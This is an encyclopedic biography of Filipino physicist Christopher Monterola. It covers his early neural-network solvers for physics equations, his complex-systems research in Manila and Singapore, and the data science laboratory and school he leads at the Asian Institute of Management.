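# Christopher Monterola: from physics in Manila to AI research at the Asian Institute of Management

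## Physics training and early work on neural networks, 1992–2005

Christopher Monterola is a Filipino physicist who heads a school of innovation and technology and runs a data science laboratory at the Asian Institute of Management (AIM), a graduate business school in Makati, Metro Manila. He earned his degrees at the University of the Philippines (UP) Diliman, did postdoctoral research in Dresden and taught physics at UP. He then moved to Singapore. According to AIM's profile, *Acd. Christopher P. Monterola*, he was the founding head of the complex systems group there at the Institute of High Performance Computing, part of the public research agency A*STAR. In 2020 the National Academy of Science and Technology of the Philippines (NAST) made him a member, or academician.

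Most of his research concerns complex systems, which have many interacting parts and collective behaviour that is hard to infer from those parts. In road traffic, for example, each driver does little more than keep a distance from the car ahead, yet one driver braking lightly can cause a jam far behind.

His main tool in the early years was the neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. It is made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a curve, often an S-shaped one, to the next layer. Training a network means gradually changing the weights until the output meets a goal. Often the goal is to reproduce known answers, such as the labels on photographs. In Monterola's first papers, the goal was instead for the output to satisfy an equation of physics.

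### Degrees and collaborators

Monterola began studying physics at UP Diliman in 1992, according to Wikipedia's *Draft:Christopher Monterola*. A contributor with a declared connection to him wrote the biography, and a Wikipedia reviewer declined it in March 2023. Monterola finished a bachelor's degree in applied physics, magna cum laude, in 1997 and a master's in physics in 1999. Official sources agree on those years but differ on the doctorate. The Philippine Department of Science and Technology (DOST) profile gives 2001, while *2011 NAST Outstanding Young Scientist* (Samarita, 2011), an award announcement, gives 2002. The correct year is unclear, because the DOST profile also dates one of his 2001 papers to 2010, and the prize he won for his dissertation in 2002 would fit either year.

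Monterola's closest collaborator was Caesar Saloma, a physicist at UP's National Institute of Physics, who co-wrote every journal article DOST lists for Monterola up to 2004. The declined Wikipedia draft lists Saloma as his doctoral adviser and *Neural Networks: New Insights and Applications* as the title of his dissertation. After the doctorate, Monterola went to the Max Planck Institute for the Physics of Complex Systems in Dresden, where, according to the same draft, he studied the dynamics of the sense of smell.

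### How a network solves an equation of motion

An equation of motion relates an object's acceleration to its position, and solving it means finding that position at every moment. Standard numerical methods start from a known state and advance in small time steps, but the method Monterola and Saloma used does not step through time.

The network represents the unknown solution, taking a time t as input and giving the position x at that time as output. With random weights the output is nonsense, but the network is still a formula, so differentiating it gives a velocity and an acceleration. When these are put into the equation at a handful of chosen times, the two sides differ. The training error, which Monterola and Saloma call an energy function, is the sum of the squares of these differences and of any errors in the starting position and starting velocity. Training adjusts the weights to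 lower this error. The method counts as "unsupervised" because it needs no solved examples.

A small case, done by hand as an illustration, makes this concrete. Take a weight on a spring that obeys x″ = −x, starting at x(0) = 1 with velocity x′(0) = 0. The energy function is

E = Σ [x″(t) + x(t)]² + [x(0) − 1]² + [x′(0)]²,

where the sum runs over the chosen times, here 0, 0.5 and 1. In place of a network, try the formula 1 − t²/2. It meets both starting conditions, so the last two terms vanish. Its acceleration is −1, which leaves an error of −t²/2 in the equation. Adding t⁴/24 to the formula changes that error to t⁴/24.

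| Time t | Squared error of 1 − t²/2 | Squared error of 1 − t²/2 + t⁴/24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0156 | 0.000007 |
| 1 | 0.2500 | 0.0017 |
| Sum | 0.266 | 0.0017 |

Adding the extra term by hand brings the trial formula closer to the solution, as training does by adjusting the network's weights. At t = 1, the two trial formulas give 0.5 and 0.5417, while the exact solution, cos t, gives 0.5403. The starting conditions matter as much as the equation, because a weight that stays at x = 0 also satisfies x″ = −x exactly, and only the starting conditions rule it out.

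### What the papers solved, 1997–2003

In a 1998 paper in *Physical Review E*, Monterola and Saloma studied systems under constraints, using the method of Lagrange multipliers to obtain the energy function. For example, a farmer with 100 metres of fence might want the largest possible rectangular field, with sides a and b. The method combines the area ab and the fence constraint into one expression, ab − λ(2a + 2b − 100), where λ is an extra unknown, and sets its derivatives to zero. The resulting equations are all satisfied only when a = b = 25. A three-layer network with a single output learned to satisfy equations of this kind, which played the role that x″ = −x has in the spring example.

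The pair tried it on three kinds of problem: an inverse problem from nuclear reactor design, the way competing organisms (cells in a tissue, eucalyptus trees) arrange themselves, and an "ill-posed" differential equation, meaning one whose conditions do not determine a single, stable solution. *Modeling complex systems with an unsupervised Lagrangian neural network*, an abstract from a 1996 Philippine physics congress, describes a test of the first type on a cylindrical reactor. The network was given the diffusion constant and the constraint on the cylinder's radius and height, and it identified the surface area as the quantity the design minimises.

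Light in optical fibres gave the method a harder test. Monterola and Saloma (1997), in *Solving the nonlinear Schroedinger equation by neural neworks*, a congress abstract from the year of Monterola's bachelor's degree, took on the equation

−i ∂A/∂z + iαA/2 + (β/2) ∂²A/∂t² − γ|A|²A = 0.

Here A describes a light pulse at distance z along the fibre and time t. The α term represents absorption, the β term represents dispersion, which spreads the pulse out, and the γ term represents the fibre's nonlinear response, which depends on the pulse's intensity. In some pulses, called solitons, dispersion and the nonlinear response balance, and the pulse keeps returning to the same shape. According to the abstract, the advantages of a network include needing no finite differences (the usual approximation of derivatives on a grid) and, once trained, giving an immediate answer for any input.

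Monterola and Saloma reported numerical results in the journal version, *Solving the nonlinear Schrodinger equation with an unsupervised neural network* (2001). Their network had two inputs, z and t, and two outputs, for the real and imaginary parts of the complex number A. Training cut the average energy from the order of 10⁴ to 10⁻², and the solutions had normalised mean-squared errors of order 10⁻². On the usual normalisation, that means a typical deviation of about a tenth of the size of the field, accurate enough to show the shape of a pulse but modest by the standards of numerical analysis. The trained network also gave values for combinations of z and t not used in training.

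The gravitational N-body problem is to work out how N masses move under one another's pull. Two bodies have an exact formula, while three or more generally move chaotically. In *Solving the N-body gravitational problem by neural networks*, Quito, Monterola and Saloma (2000) wrote that the errors in step-by-step methods depend on the size of the step and spread from one step to the next and from one body to another, and that smaller steps require more computing. Their network produced what they call a "pseudo-analytic" solution, a single formula instead of a list of steps. The full paper appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in 2001 with Marcelino Quito as first author.

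In a chaotic system, a tiny early discrepancy grows into a large one, so a small error in the equation guarantees that such a formula will give an accurate orbit only for a while. Saz Ulibarrena, Horn and colleagues (2023) note in *A hybrid approach for solving the gravitational N-body problem* that neural-network studies of the problem have commonly covered short time spans, over which accumulated error is hardly noticeable.

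In a 2003 paper in *Optics Communications*, Monterola and Saloma returned to the Schrödinger equation to address a related difficulty, estimating the error in the solution. The energy function measures how far a formula is from satisfying the equation, which differs from its distance to the true answer. In the spring example at t = 1, the first trial formula has an error of 0.5 in the equation but only 0.04 in the position. When there is no exact solution to compare against, a user needs some way to estimate the second error from the first. Chuprov, Efremenko and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling transformation of the multimode nonlinear Schrödinger equation for physics-informed neural networks*, cite the 2003 paper for another result, that training converges much more slowly on the nonlinear equation than on the linear one.

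### Relation to physics-informed neural networks

Researchers now call a network of this kind a physics-informed neural network. The name goes back to *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)* by Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), which also has the nonlinear Schrödinger equation as one of its examples. Their training error has three parts, one for the initial data, one for the boundary conditions and one for violations of the equation at a set of chosen points. Monterola and Saloma had also built their energy function from the equation and its boundary conditions, and their network also output the real and imaginary parts of the solution.

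Much of the change in between was in computing tools. Training needs the network's derivatives, which researchers in the 1990s typically worked out by hand for each network and equation. Software now does this by automatic differentiation. It records every elementary operation in the network and applies the chain rule to each, which gives exact derivatives for almost any equation a user types in. The computations are also larger. Chuprov and colleagues, who work at Huawei and the German Aerospace Center, used a network of six blocks with 150 units each, trained it at 240,000 or more sample points, and ran it for two to five hours on a graphics processor. They quote an estimate that the number of papers on applications of the method rose from 30 in 2018 to 1,300 in 2021.

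Monterola and Saloma were not the first to use neural networks to solve differential equations. In a second congress abstract, *Solving complex differential equation using unsupervised neural networks* (1998), they wrote that the ability of networks to solve such equations "was demonstrated recently", and presented their own contribution as a general method for equations with complex-valued solutions. M. W. M. G. Dissanayake and Nhan Phan-Thien had turned partial differential equations into a minimisation problem for a neural network in 1994. Isaac Lagaris, Aristidis Likas and Dimitrios Fotiadis published a widely cited version in 1998, in which part of the trial solution meets the boundary conditions by construction. The chemical engineers Parisi, Mariani and Laborde, in *Solving differential equations with unsupervised neural networks*, applied what they call a recent method to a chemical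 reactor and reached a mean-squared error of about 10⁻⁹. That is far below the figure for the light pulse, but the equations were different, so comparing the errors does little to show which group had the better network.

Later researchers have cited the Manila papers unevenly. Chuprov and colleagues cite those of 2001 and 2003, alongside modern work, as examples of physics-informed networks applied to the Schrödinger equation. Saz Ulibarrena and colleagues date such networks to 2019, write that nobody has yet applied them to astrophysics, and do not cite the 2001 N-body paper. Their statement may be true of methods that carry the modern name, but if it refers to the underlying idea, it is hard to reconcile with the 2001 paper, which trained a network on the motion of gravitating bodies without solved examples.

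A better-known attempt on that problem took the opposite approach. In *Newton vs the machine*, Breen, Foley and colleagues (2019) used a very precise conventional program to solve many three-body cases, then trained a network on the results. Such a network can quickly solve new cases with starting positions like those it was trained on, but someone must first solve the training cases by conventional means.

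The 2001 Schrödinger paper also claimed that the method is "universal" and applies to other complex differential equations. In principle one can write down an energy function for any of them, but training may not reduce it. Chuprov and colleagues found that a straightforward physics-informed network fails on the equations for a fibre that carries several light patterns at once. Some coefficients there are many orders of magnitude larger than others, so the small terms have too little effect on training. The network worked only after they rescaled the largest coefficient.

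Speed is also a weakness. Chuprov and colleagues acknowledge that, for a fibre with a single light pattern, training takes longer than the standard numerical method and the networks cannot yet compete with it. Neural solvers still lagged in one dimension in October 2026, when Haight, Rodriguez and Roudenko (2026), in *Soliton profiles in 1D*, compared several improved versions on the steady pulse shapes of Schrödinger-type equations. They found all of them less accurate and less efficient than a classical iteration. They see more promise in higher dimensions, where grids need much more computation.

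### Noise that helps a network

Samarita's 2011 award text leaves out the equation solvers and begins its account of Monterola's findings with his work on networks that benefit from noise. The underlying effect, stochastic resonance, occurs in devices with a threshold, including nerve cells, which detect a faint signal best at an intermediate level of noise. For example, a detector that fires when its input exceeds 1 never fires without noise, even when a signal of 0.8 is present. With random noise spread evenly between −1 and 1, it fires 40 per cent of the time when the signal is present and never when it is absent, so the firing carries information. With noise between −10 and 10, it fires 49 per cent of the time with the signal and 45 per cent without, so the firing carries little information.

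In a 2002 paper in *Physical Review Letters*, Monterola and Saloma studied how noise affects a trained network of threshold units. They had trained the network without noise to process signals strong enough to cross the threshold. When they added ambient noise, the network could also process signals below the threshold without retraining, because the noise lifted faint signals over the threshold often enough for the trained connections to process them. The noise helped only within a much narrower range of strengths than in a single threshold unit, and it hardly affected the processing of strong signals. This explains why noise can help trained networks in some cases and have little effect in others, two observations that had seemed to conflict, because the benefit is limited to faint signals.

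In Dresden, Monterola took the question further with Martin Zapotocky. In their 2005 paper, *Interplay of noise and recurrence enhances spatial categorization in neural networks*, they began with a feed-forward network, in which signals pass once from input to output, trained to sort spatial patterns of nerve activity into categories. They then reconnected it so that activity fed back into the network (recurrence), which let it work on the same faint pattern repeatedly. In the presence of noise, the reconnected network sorted patterns correctly over a wider range of stimulus strengths, and did so more evenly across that range. It also recognised stimuli below the threshold, and the best noise level was well above the strength of the stimulus. The same combination of feedback and noise failed in a simpler associative memory, a network that recalls stored patterns from partial cues.

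## Complex systems research in Manila and Singapore, 2005–2017

After Dresden, Monterola returned to the National Institute of Physics at UP Diliman, where he became an associate professor and coordinated the Instrumentation Physics Laboratory (IPL). He began bringing together the institute's complexity researchers in the late 2000s, according to *Dr. Monterola heads Singapore complex systems team* (2012), a notice on the IPL Complex Systems Group's own site. Six doctoral students he had mentored graduated in 2011. One was Erika Fille Legara, whom UP named its most outstanding PhD graduate that year and who kept writing papers with him for the next decade. *Christopher Monterola*, an entry in Academic Tree, an online genealogy of researchers, also lists Rene Batac and Ranzivelle Marianne Roxas as his graduate students.

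The publications that DOST lists for these years cover an unusually wide range of subjects. Monterola and Batac studied the stability of piles of mixed grains, and he and Roxas studied how seating arrangement affects learning in a classroom. Other papers are about earnings in multilevel marketing, the spread of cracks, and predicting hit songs with neural networks. Another, from 2010, reports that the worn tip of a piece of chalk is characteristic of the person who wrote with it.

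### Avalanches in systems with losses

A sandpile built one grain at a time steepens until it begins to slide. Most slides are small, and a few are very large. In 1987 Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed a simple model of such a pile. It settles, without outside tuning, at a point where avalanches of all sizes occur, a tendency they called self-organised criticality.

Monterola worked on a version of the model that has no geometry. Each site holds either no grain or one. When a site that already holds a grain receives another, it topples and passes both grains to two sites chosen at random, which may topple in turn. An avalanche is the whole cascade set off by one added grain.

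How far the cascade spreads depends on the branching ratio σ, the average number of further topplings that each toppling directly causes. The average size of an avalanche follows in two lines, as *Self-organized (quasi-)criticality*, a paper on a related model, shows. An avalanche of s topplings consists of the first one and s − 1 that other topplings caused. On average, s topplings cause σs others. Writing ⟨s⟩ for the mean size,

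⟨s⟩ − 1 = σ⟨s⟩, so ⟨s⟩ = 1/(1 − σ).

The mean is 10 topplings at σ = 0.9 and 100 at σ = 0.99. At σ = 1, the critical point, the formula has no finite value, and only the size of the system limits the avalanches. Above 1, a cascade can easily run through the entire system.

If toppling never destroys grains, the pile reaches σ = 1 by itself. Let p be the share of sites that hold a grain. Each toppling sends out two grains, and each grain sets off another toppling with probability p, so σ = 2p. When p is below one half, avalanches die out early, few grains leave over the edge, and the pile fills up. Above one half, avalanches carry out more grains than arrive, and the pile thins. The pile therefore settles at p = 1/2, where σ = 1.

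Most real systems have losses, such as heat from friction or a signal that nobody passes on. In *Self-organized branching processes* (1996), Lauritsen, Zapperi and Stanley worked out what happens to the model when a fraction ε of the grains vanishes during avalanches. The share of loaded sites still settles at one half, but σ falls to 1 − ε, so any loss keeps the system below the critical point. Avalanches average 10 topplings when losses are 10 per cent and 100 when they are 1 per cent.

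Juanico, Monterola and Saloma, in *Criticality of a dissipative self-organized branching process in a dynamic population*, a preprint of work they published in 2007, looked for a way around this result. They added a slow process that runs between avalanches. Empty sites become loaded with probability η ("birth"), and loaded sites become empty with probability λ ("death"). In a large system these changes outweigh the effect of any single avalanche, and p settles where births balance deaths:

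(1 − p)η = pλ, so p = η/(η + λ).

If losses are again 10 per cent, σ = 2 × 0.9 × p, which equals 1 when p is about 0.556. Births and deaths hold p at that value if λ/η = 0.8. Births keep more sites loaded than avalanches alone would, and the extra loaded sites make up for the lost grains. Juanico and colleagues also allowed a toppling site to pass on one grain and keep the other. They simulated 131,071 sites, with a fifth of topplings losing both grains, and the avalanche sizes followed the same law as in a pile without losses. Avalanches four times as large occurred one eighth as often.

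The model's weak point is that it needs λ/η to be 0.8, but nothing in it moves the ratio towards that value. If the ratio is 1, p returns to one half, σ to 0.9 and the average avalanche to 10 topplings. In a companion paper, *Self-organized criticality in nonconservative mean-field sandpiles*, Juanico describes the matching condition as an assumption that essentially guarantees σ = 1. Bonachela and Muñoz focused their criticism on this point in *Self-organization without conservation* (2009). They found that a case with only births and 25 per cent losses was critical at only one birth rate, about 0.00023, and that the required rate changes with the size of the system. They proposed calling such models "self-organised quasi-critical".

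That objection seems right about the word "self-organised". The narrower result still holds that a system with losses can be critical if something replaces its losses at the right rate. DOST nonetheless credits Monterola and his co-workers with a mathematical proof that self-organisation can occur despite losses.

The application to animals is also less settled than the mathematics. For fish, a grain represents a stimulus and an avalanche represents a group of fish that copy one another. In catch data on tuna, very large schools are rarer than the critical law predicts. Juanico and colleagues attributed this to a death rate too high for the matching condition, meaning that excited fish calm down too readily. Juanico fitted the same data with a model that met the condition but had a population too small to reach the critical point. If both explanations fit the data, the fit is not enough to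 choose between them.

### Finding frames in the news

The group's work on society included a study of how newspapers framed the dispute over whether the Philippine state should promote contraception. Framing an issue means emphasizing some aspects of it, so that a reader sees, say, a problem of poverty instead of morals. Philippine politicians had argued over the state's role since the 1970s, with the Catholic Church hierarchy leading the opposition. Legara and Monterola worked on the study with Clarissa David, from UP's College of Mass Communication, and Jenna Mae Atun, from its School of Economics.

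Researchers usually find frames by reading articles and coding them by hand. Legara, Monterola and colleagues (2008), in *News framing of population and family planning issues via semantic network analysis*, instead built a network from 146 articles that the *Manila Bulletin* had published between 1988 and 2007. Its nodes are concepts, and a link joins two concepts that occur near each other. A few concepts had very many links, which suggested that the articles revolved around a handful of central ideas. The team then looked for clusters of closely linked concepts and found three:

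| Frame | Typical words |
|---|---|
| Development | population, family planning, reproductive health |
| Maternal health | medical, pill, drug, death, infant, abortion |
| Catholic Church | anti-abortion, sexual, Catholic Church |

The words listed for each cluster come from Bahay Kubo Research's *A network analysis on the population and family planning issues*, a summary of the 2010 journal version. Legara and colleagues concluded that policy had stalled because the sides were discussing the subject in mismatched frames. The network is better evidence that the frames were mismatched than that the mismatch stalled policy. It shows that certain words appeared together in one newspaper, but a legislature can also stall because a powerful church lobbies against a bill whose contents everyone understands.

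*News Frames of the Population Issue in the Philippines* (David, Legara and colleagues, 2014), a larger follow-up, used 346 articles from three English-language dailies and described the procedure in detail. The researchers replaced words such as "the" and "of" with placeholders, which preserved the distances between the remaining words. They also merged different names for the same thing, so "Catholic Church" and the bishops' conference became a single concept. They then moved a 20-word window, about the length of a sentence, through the text and strengthened the link between two concepts each time both appeared in it. For each of six labels for the issue, such as "reproductive health" and "population control", they kept the concepts with the strongest links.

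The label "reproductive health" occurred most often with "youth", and also with women, health and education, while "population control" occurred mainly with the church. Supporters of family planning had avoided the latter phrase since the 1980s because it recalled programmes of forced sterilisation, so it was used largely by their opponents. A count of single words would miss these associations. The method still leaves much to judgment. The researchers chose the six labels and decided which words to merge, and David and colleagues acknowledge that someone must always interpret the finished network.

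### The move to Singapore

By May 2012 Monterola was heading complex systems research at the Institute of High Performance Computing (IHPC), where Legara had started as a scientist before him. His Asian Institute of Management faculty page, *Christopher P. Monterola, PhD*, lists him as senior scientist and manager of the Complex Systems group at IHPC, and as principal investigator in A*STAR's research programme on urban systems. He was also an adjunct senior research fellow at Nanyang Technological University's Complexity Institute. He kept some ties with Manila. UP's Complexity Science Group lists papers from 2012 and 2014 that he wrote with James Christopher Pang and Johnrob Bantang on how networks of model neurons synchronize.

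In Singapore, the IHPC team had a detailed record of what millions of people did, which the Manila projects had mostly lacked. Commuters there touch a smart card to a gate when they enter and leave a station. The Land Transport Authority gave the team a week of anonymised card data, covering over 14 million train journeys on 2 million cards. Each record contains the two stations, the time of entry and the length of the trip, but not the route, the crowd on the platform or the trains that were too full to board.

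*Simulating Congestion Dynamics of Train Rapid Transit using Smart Card Data* (Othman, Legara and colleagues, 2014) filled that gap with an agent-based model, which tracks every commuter and train individually to show their combined effects. Monterola was the corresponding author. The team had earlier modelled a single line, and the new model covered all seven lines then running, with 121 stations.

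### How the train model works

Trains enter at one end of a line and stop at every platform on the way to the other end. A new train sets out every 1.5 to 4.5 minutes during rush hours (7:30 to 9:30 a.m. and 5:30 to 7:30 p.m.) and every 4.5 to 7.5 minutes at other times. Trains wait 55 to 65 seconds at stations where lines meet and 30 to 40 seconds at other stations. Each train holds 1,920 people on the main lines and 105 on the light-rail lines.

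Each commuter in the model corresponds to a card record and appears at the recorded station and time. The commuter walks to the platform, waits, boards if there is room, changes lines if necessary, and walks out at the destination. If the train is full, the commuter waits for the next one, and the program counts a missed train. The model calculates the length of each trip from the walking, waiting and riding, without being given the real length.

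Many pairs of stations have more than one sensible route between them, so the team used recorded travel times to infer what share of commuters took each route. If commuters use two routes, the times tend to bunch around two values. Suppose trips between two stations bunch around 25 and 32 minutes, with 70 per cent of them in the first bunch. The program fits a curve to each bunch, matches the curves to routes of suitable length, and sends each simulated commuter along the faster route with a probability of 70 per cent.

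To test the model, Othman and colleagues compared simulated and real travel times for pairs of stations with at least 2,000 journeys in a day. That gave 653 comparisons over the week, each using 30 runs of the simulation. Their main measure, the Bhattacharyya coefficient, averaged 0.936, where 0 means two distributions do not overlap and 1 means they are identical.

This score is good, but the coefficient is a lenient measure. If half of real commuters took a short route and half a long one, while the model sent 80 per cent by the short route, the coefficient would still be 0.95. Two stricter measures averaged about 0.8, which the team thought might reflect noise in the samples. The test is also not fully independent, because the route probabilities came from recorded travel times. It covered only the busiest connections, 89 on the Monday, out of 14,520 possible ordered pairs of stations.

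For some long trips that began at the second-to-last station on a line, the real travel times included a cluster of slow journeys that the model did not reproduce. Earlier research on Singapore had suggested that some passengers first ride back to the terminus to get a seat, which the simulated commuters do not do. Since the model matched shorter trips from the same station well, the team concluded that this behaviour, rather than full trains, caused the delay.

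### How close the network was to its limit

The team then varied the number of passengers, randomly sampling the 2,078,010 journeys made on the Monday to simulate lower demand and duplicating journeys to simulate higher demand, up to about 6 million. A rise of about 10 per cent hardly lengthened the average trip, but it nearly tripled the number of missed trains, from 22,000 to 62,000. Beyond that, travel times and missed trains both climbed steeply, which Othman and colleagues describe as exponential growth.

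The arithmetic of queues helps explain why trouble starts so suddenly. If every train reaching a platform has room for 500 more people and 490 arrive between trains, nobody waits for a second train. If 510 arrive, the first train leaves 10 people behind, the second 20 and the tenth 100, and the queue keeps growing until the rush ends. A small change in demand is enough to turn a queue that clears with each train into one that keeps growing, and in a connected network the delays spread.

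The figure of 10 per cent is approximate. The turning point lay between 2 and 3 million journeys and differed for each measure of service. The trial also assumed that operators ran trains at rush-hour frequency from 6 to 11 in the morning and from 4 to 9 in the evening, much longer than in the model's ordinary day, which made the estimate more favourable to the network. The team had estimated the train timetable from public information, including the first and last departures, and warned that the crowding and missed-train figures depend heavily on it. Their walking times were also rough, but this matters less because most walks take under two minutes. They called the scenarios preliminary and asked for further calibration, including on days with breakdowns or large public events. The results suggest that the system had little spare capacity, but the exact margin is unknown.

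A test in Singapore examined whether the city could gain room by persuading people to travel at other times. An Australian scheme that rewarded early travel had drawn 23 per cent of commuters. The Singapore test shifted a chosen share of those who entered between 7 and 9 in the morning to between 6 and 7, and the same share of those who entered between 6 and 8 in the evening to between 8 and 9. About 40 per cent of all journeys began in the two original periods.

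The gain was modest, and was largest when 20 per cent of these commuters, about 8 per cent of the day's journeys, shifted their travel. It was smaller when 30 per cent did. A plausible reason is that the test moved people from two-hour periods into single hours, where enough of them would create a new peak. Once demand had passed the turning point, neither shifted travel nor longer rush-hour service was enough. Othman and colleagues suggested more frequent trains, new lines, or measures that change where people travel as well as when.

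A crowd limit worked better. If stations stopped admitting people once 3,000 were inside (9,000 at stations where lines meet), service improved considerably for those who got in. But at 6 million journeys, the rule turned away more than 652,000 people. The model did not include buses or taxis, so it could not show whether they could carry the people turned away.

### Other Singapore research and awards

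Monterola's research covered a broad range of subjects besides trains. The Asian Institute of Management lists a 2013 paper, written with the urban researcher Michael Batty, that simulates how land-use patterns emerge as activities cluster and disperse. In 2016, Bo Yang and Monterola proposed a way for vehicles to cross an intersection without a central controller. Other studies were aimed at finding the core genes in human regulatory networks and grouping older people by patterns of health and disease.

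Monterola received his main personal honours from this period during his Manila years. According to AIM, these were an achievement award from the National Research Council of the Philippines in 2008 and the national academy's Outstanding Young Scientist award in 2011. His prizes from Singapore were team awards. In 2013, a group of ten that included Monterola and Legara won the IEEE SCALE Challenge, a computing contest, with a system for modelling sustainable cities. The train study won its four authors a best workshop paper award at the International Conference on Computational Science, and the rail operator SMRT gave IHPC an innovation prize for the work of another four-person team that included Monterola. The last of these team prizes came in 2016, according to the Asian Institute of Management's *Erika Fille T. Legara, PhD*, when Legara, Monterola and J. F. Valenzuela, a co-author from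 the Manila years, won the Singapore prize in a United Nations competition for ideas on sustainable cities.

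## Building a laboratory, a school and degrees at AIM, 2017–2026

Monterola returned to Manila as AIM was opening its School of Innovation, Technology and Entrepreneurship. The school was established in November 2017, according to the Asian Institute of Management's *About the School*, and the declined Wikipedia draft dates his posts at AIM from the same month. AIM's biography of him gives neither a date nor a reason for the move. He explained what he wanted to do at AIM when he spoke at the launch of the school's laboratory in March 2018. He said that everyone understands that science and technology can improve life, but "excellent execution has always been the problem", according to GMA News' *First data science lab in the PHL launched*.

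Legara also came back in 2017, after almost six years in Singapore, to direct AIM's new master's programme in data science. In an interview for Asian Scientist Magazine's *Asia's Rising Scientists* (2022), she said that most empirical research on cities concerns places such as Singapore, London and Zurich. She hoped that the methods the team had developed in Singapore would also work in developing countries. She named organisations' reluctance to share data as an obstacle in both Singapore and the Philippines. The Singapore train model had depended on card records from a government agency.

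### The laboratory and its supercomputer

AIM calls the Analytics, Computing, and Complex Systems Laboratory (ACCeSs) the first corporate data science laboratory in the Philippines. "Corporate" seems to refer to its work with companies, since AIM owns and runs it. At the launch, Monterola named urban development and transport in Metro Manila as a main target, along with the gap between graduates' skills and the available jobs. He was already talking to the secretary of trade and industry, Ramon Lopez, whose department launched the national AI roadmap three years later.

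The laboratory opened with a 500-teraflop supercomputer from the Taiwanese company Acer, with 500 terabytes of storage. The foundation of Stan Shih, Acer's founder, donated the machine. At the launch, Shih told the Philippine News Agency that he had been on AIM's board of governors for more than 30 years (*AIM, Acer launch PH’s 1st data science corporate lab*).

A teraflop is a trillion arithmetic operations per second on numbers with a decimal point. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one such operation a second, they would need about 17 hours to do what the machine does in one second.

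A chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. Rankings of scientific supercomputers use 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. Neural networks usually work with 16-bit numbers, which have about three, and AI chips process these many times faster. AIM does not state which precision its figure uses, so comparing it with a newer chip gives two possible results.

The manufacturer ASUS built a supercomputer in Taiwan from 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Its total speed for 64-bit numbers is 45.82 petaflops (a petaflop is 1,000 teraflops), or about 45 teraflops per chip, so AIM's machine would have equalled 11 H100s. For 16-bit numbers, Nvidia rates one H100 at nearly 1,000 teraflops, about twice the speed of AIM's whole machine. The H100 dates from 2022, and Nvidia's later chips are faster at AI work.

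The Asian Institute of Management's *Analytics, Computing, and Complex Systems Laboratory* now gives the supercomputer's speed as 1.2 petaflops, as does 2nd Opinion's *Acer supercomputer boosts AIM artificial intelligence education*. That equals about 27 H100 chips at 64-bit precision, or slightly more than one at 16-bit precision. AIM gives no date for the increase and does not describe any new hardware. Either added chips or a count at lower precision would explain the higher figure.

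The machine's rank is also hard to check. Upgrade Magazine's *AIM to produce highly-trained data scientists* (2018) called it the fastest in the Philippines and the second fastest in Southeast Asia, while GMA News said only that it was among the fastest in the region. AIM still calls it the fastest in the country, without citing a ranking or a test.

Even at the higher speed, the machine is small for training large language models. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. AIM's machine would need roughly eight years to perform that many, running continuously at its full 1.2 petaflops. It is better suited to the smaller models that researchers use for traffic or forecasting.

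### How the laboratory works with others

Monterola has run ACCeSs from the start as executive managing director. Legara became his deputy, and Christian Alis, who now directs the master's programme in data science, is a senior data scientist there. AIM credits the laboratory's scientists with a total of more than 200 publications. That total is a poor measure of the laboratory's own output, because AIM also credits Monterola alone with over 100, many of them from Manila and Singapore.

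Some projects come through the data science master's, which students finish with a capstone project for a company or other organisation. The laboratory's researchers mentor them. Other projects bring faculty and graduate students together with policymakers and executives. AIM describes these partnerships without naming client companies or giving fees, so it is unclear how much of the work is commercial.

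The terms are clearer for one public project, MINERVA (Monitoring of Indicators for Efficient Redevelopment and Value Assessment), which the Asian Institute of Management's *ACCeSsLab* describes. The Department of Science and Technology pays for it, and AIM works with the city of Baguio and the University of the Philippines Baguio. The project supports the city's plans for urban and ecological renewal. The city can act on the researchers' results, which is close to what Monterola had meant by execution.

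ACCeSs won two international honours in 2019. That April, AACSB (2019), which accredits business schools, chose it as one of 21 innovations to highlight. Mateo (2019) reported in *AIM cops Asia Awards for tech innovation program* that it also won the technological innovation prize at the first Asia Awards of Times Higher Education, a London-based publisher. The laboratory was little more than a year old at the time. By AIM's own account, both awards recognised how it worked with partners, and neither measured whether a company or a city benefited.

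### The Aboitiz gift

In May 2019 the Aboitiz Group, a Philippine conglomerate, pledged through its corporate foundation to give AIM US$10 million, or about half a billion pesos. Cahiles-Magkilat and Nazario (2019) reported in *Aboitiz Group funds P500-M new innovation school at AIM* that the agreement would run for six years. Jikyeong Kang, AIM's president and dean, called it the largest cash gift in the institute's history. AIM renamed the school the Aboitiz School of Innovation, Technology, and Entrepreneurship (ASITE), with Monterola as its head.

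The money supports degree programmes, professorial chairs, interest-free student loans and better facilities. It funded two Aboitiz Chairs in Data Science, which went to Monterola and Legara, according to Valdez in *Aboitiz Group endows new AIM institute*. Erramon Aboitiz, who chaired the foundation when it made the gift, became chairman of AIM's board of trustees in September 2023, according to *Asian Institute of Management appoints Erramon Aboitiz as the new chairman* in People's Journal.

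Most figures on the results come from the donor, the Aboitiz Group. According to its *Aboitiz Endowment to AIM Supports the Next Generation of Filipino Tech Leaders* (2026), the loan fund has paid out US$4.6 million since 2021, and the gift has helped "hundreds of Filipinos" towards careers in technology and data science. The gift enlarged and renamed a school that had already been open for a year and a half, although the group writes that it funded the school's creation.

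Gilbert Chua, a physicist then working for the government, faced fees of about 1.5 million pesos for the master's in data science. He told Context.ph's *Aboitiz’s big bet on data science bears fruit* (2026) that an interest-free loan covered almost 90 per cent of the cost. He later became a principal data scientist at Aboitiz Data Innovation, part of the donor's group. If every loan were the size of his, about 1.35 million pesos, US$4.6 million would pay for somewhat fewer than 200 students. The cost to the fund could be much lower than the total lent, because it can lend repaid money again.

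Chua's story is both an example of the programme and an advertisement for it. The Aboitiz Group does not say how many people have borrowed, or what share of them finished their degrees or repaid their loans. No independent evaluation of the school or its loan fund appears to exist. A useful one would compare borrowers with similar applicants who did not get a loan, since people admitted to a selective degree might have done well anyway.

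### The degrees

Enrolment at the school rose from 75 students in 2017 to 167 in 2019, and AIM expected more than 200 in 2020. Part of the growth came from adding a data science degree, since the 2017 figure covers only entrepreneurship and innovation. In BusinessWorld's *The Next 50 and Beyond*, AIM described the laboratory as connecting the three programmes.

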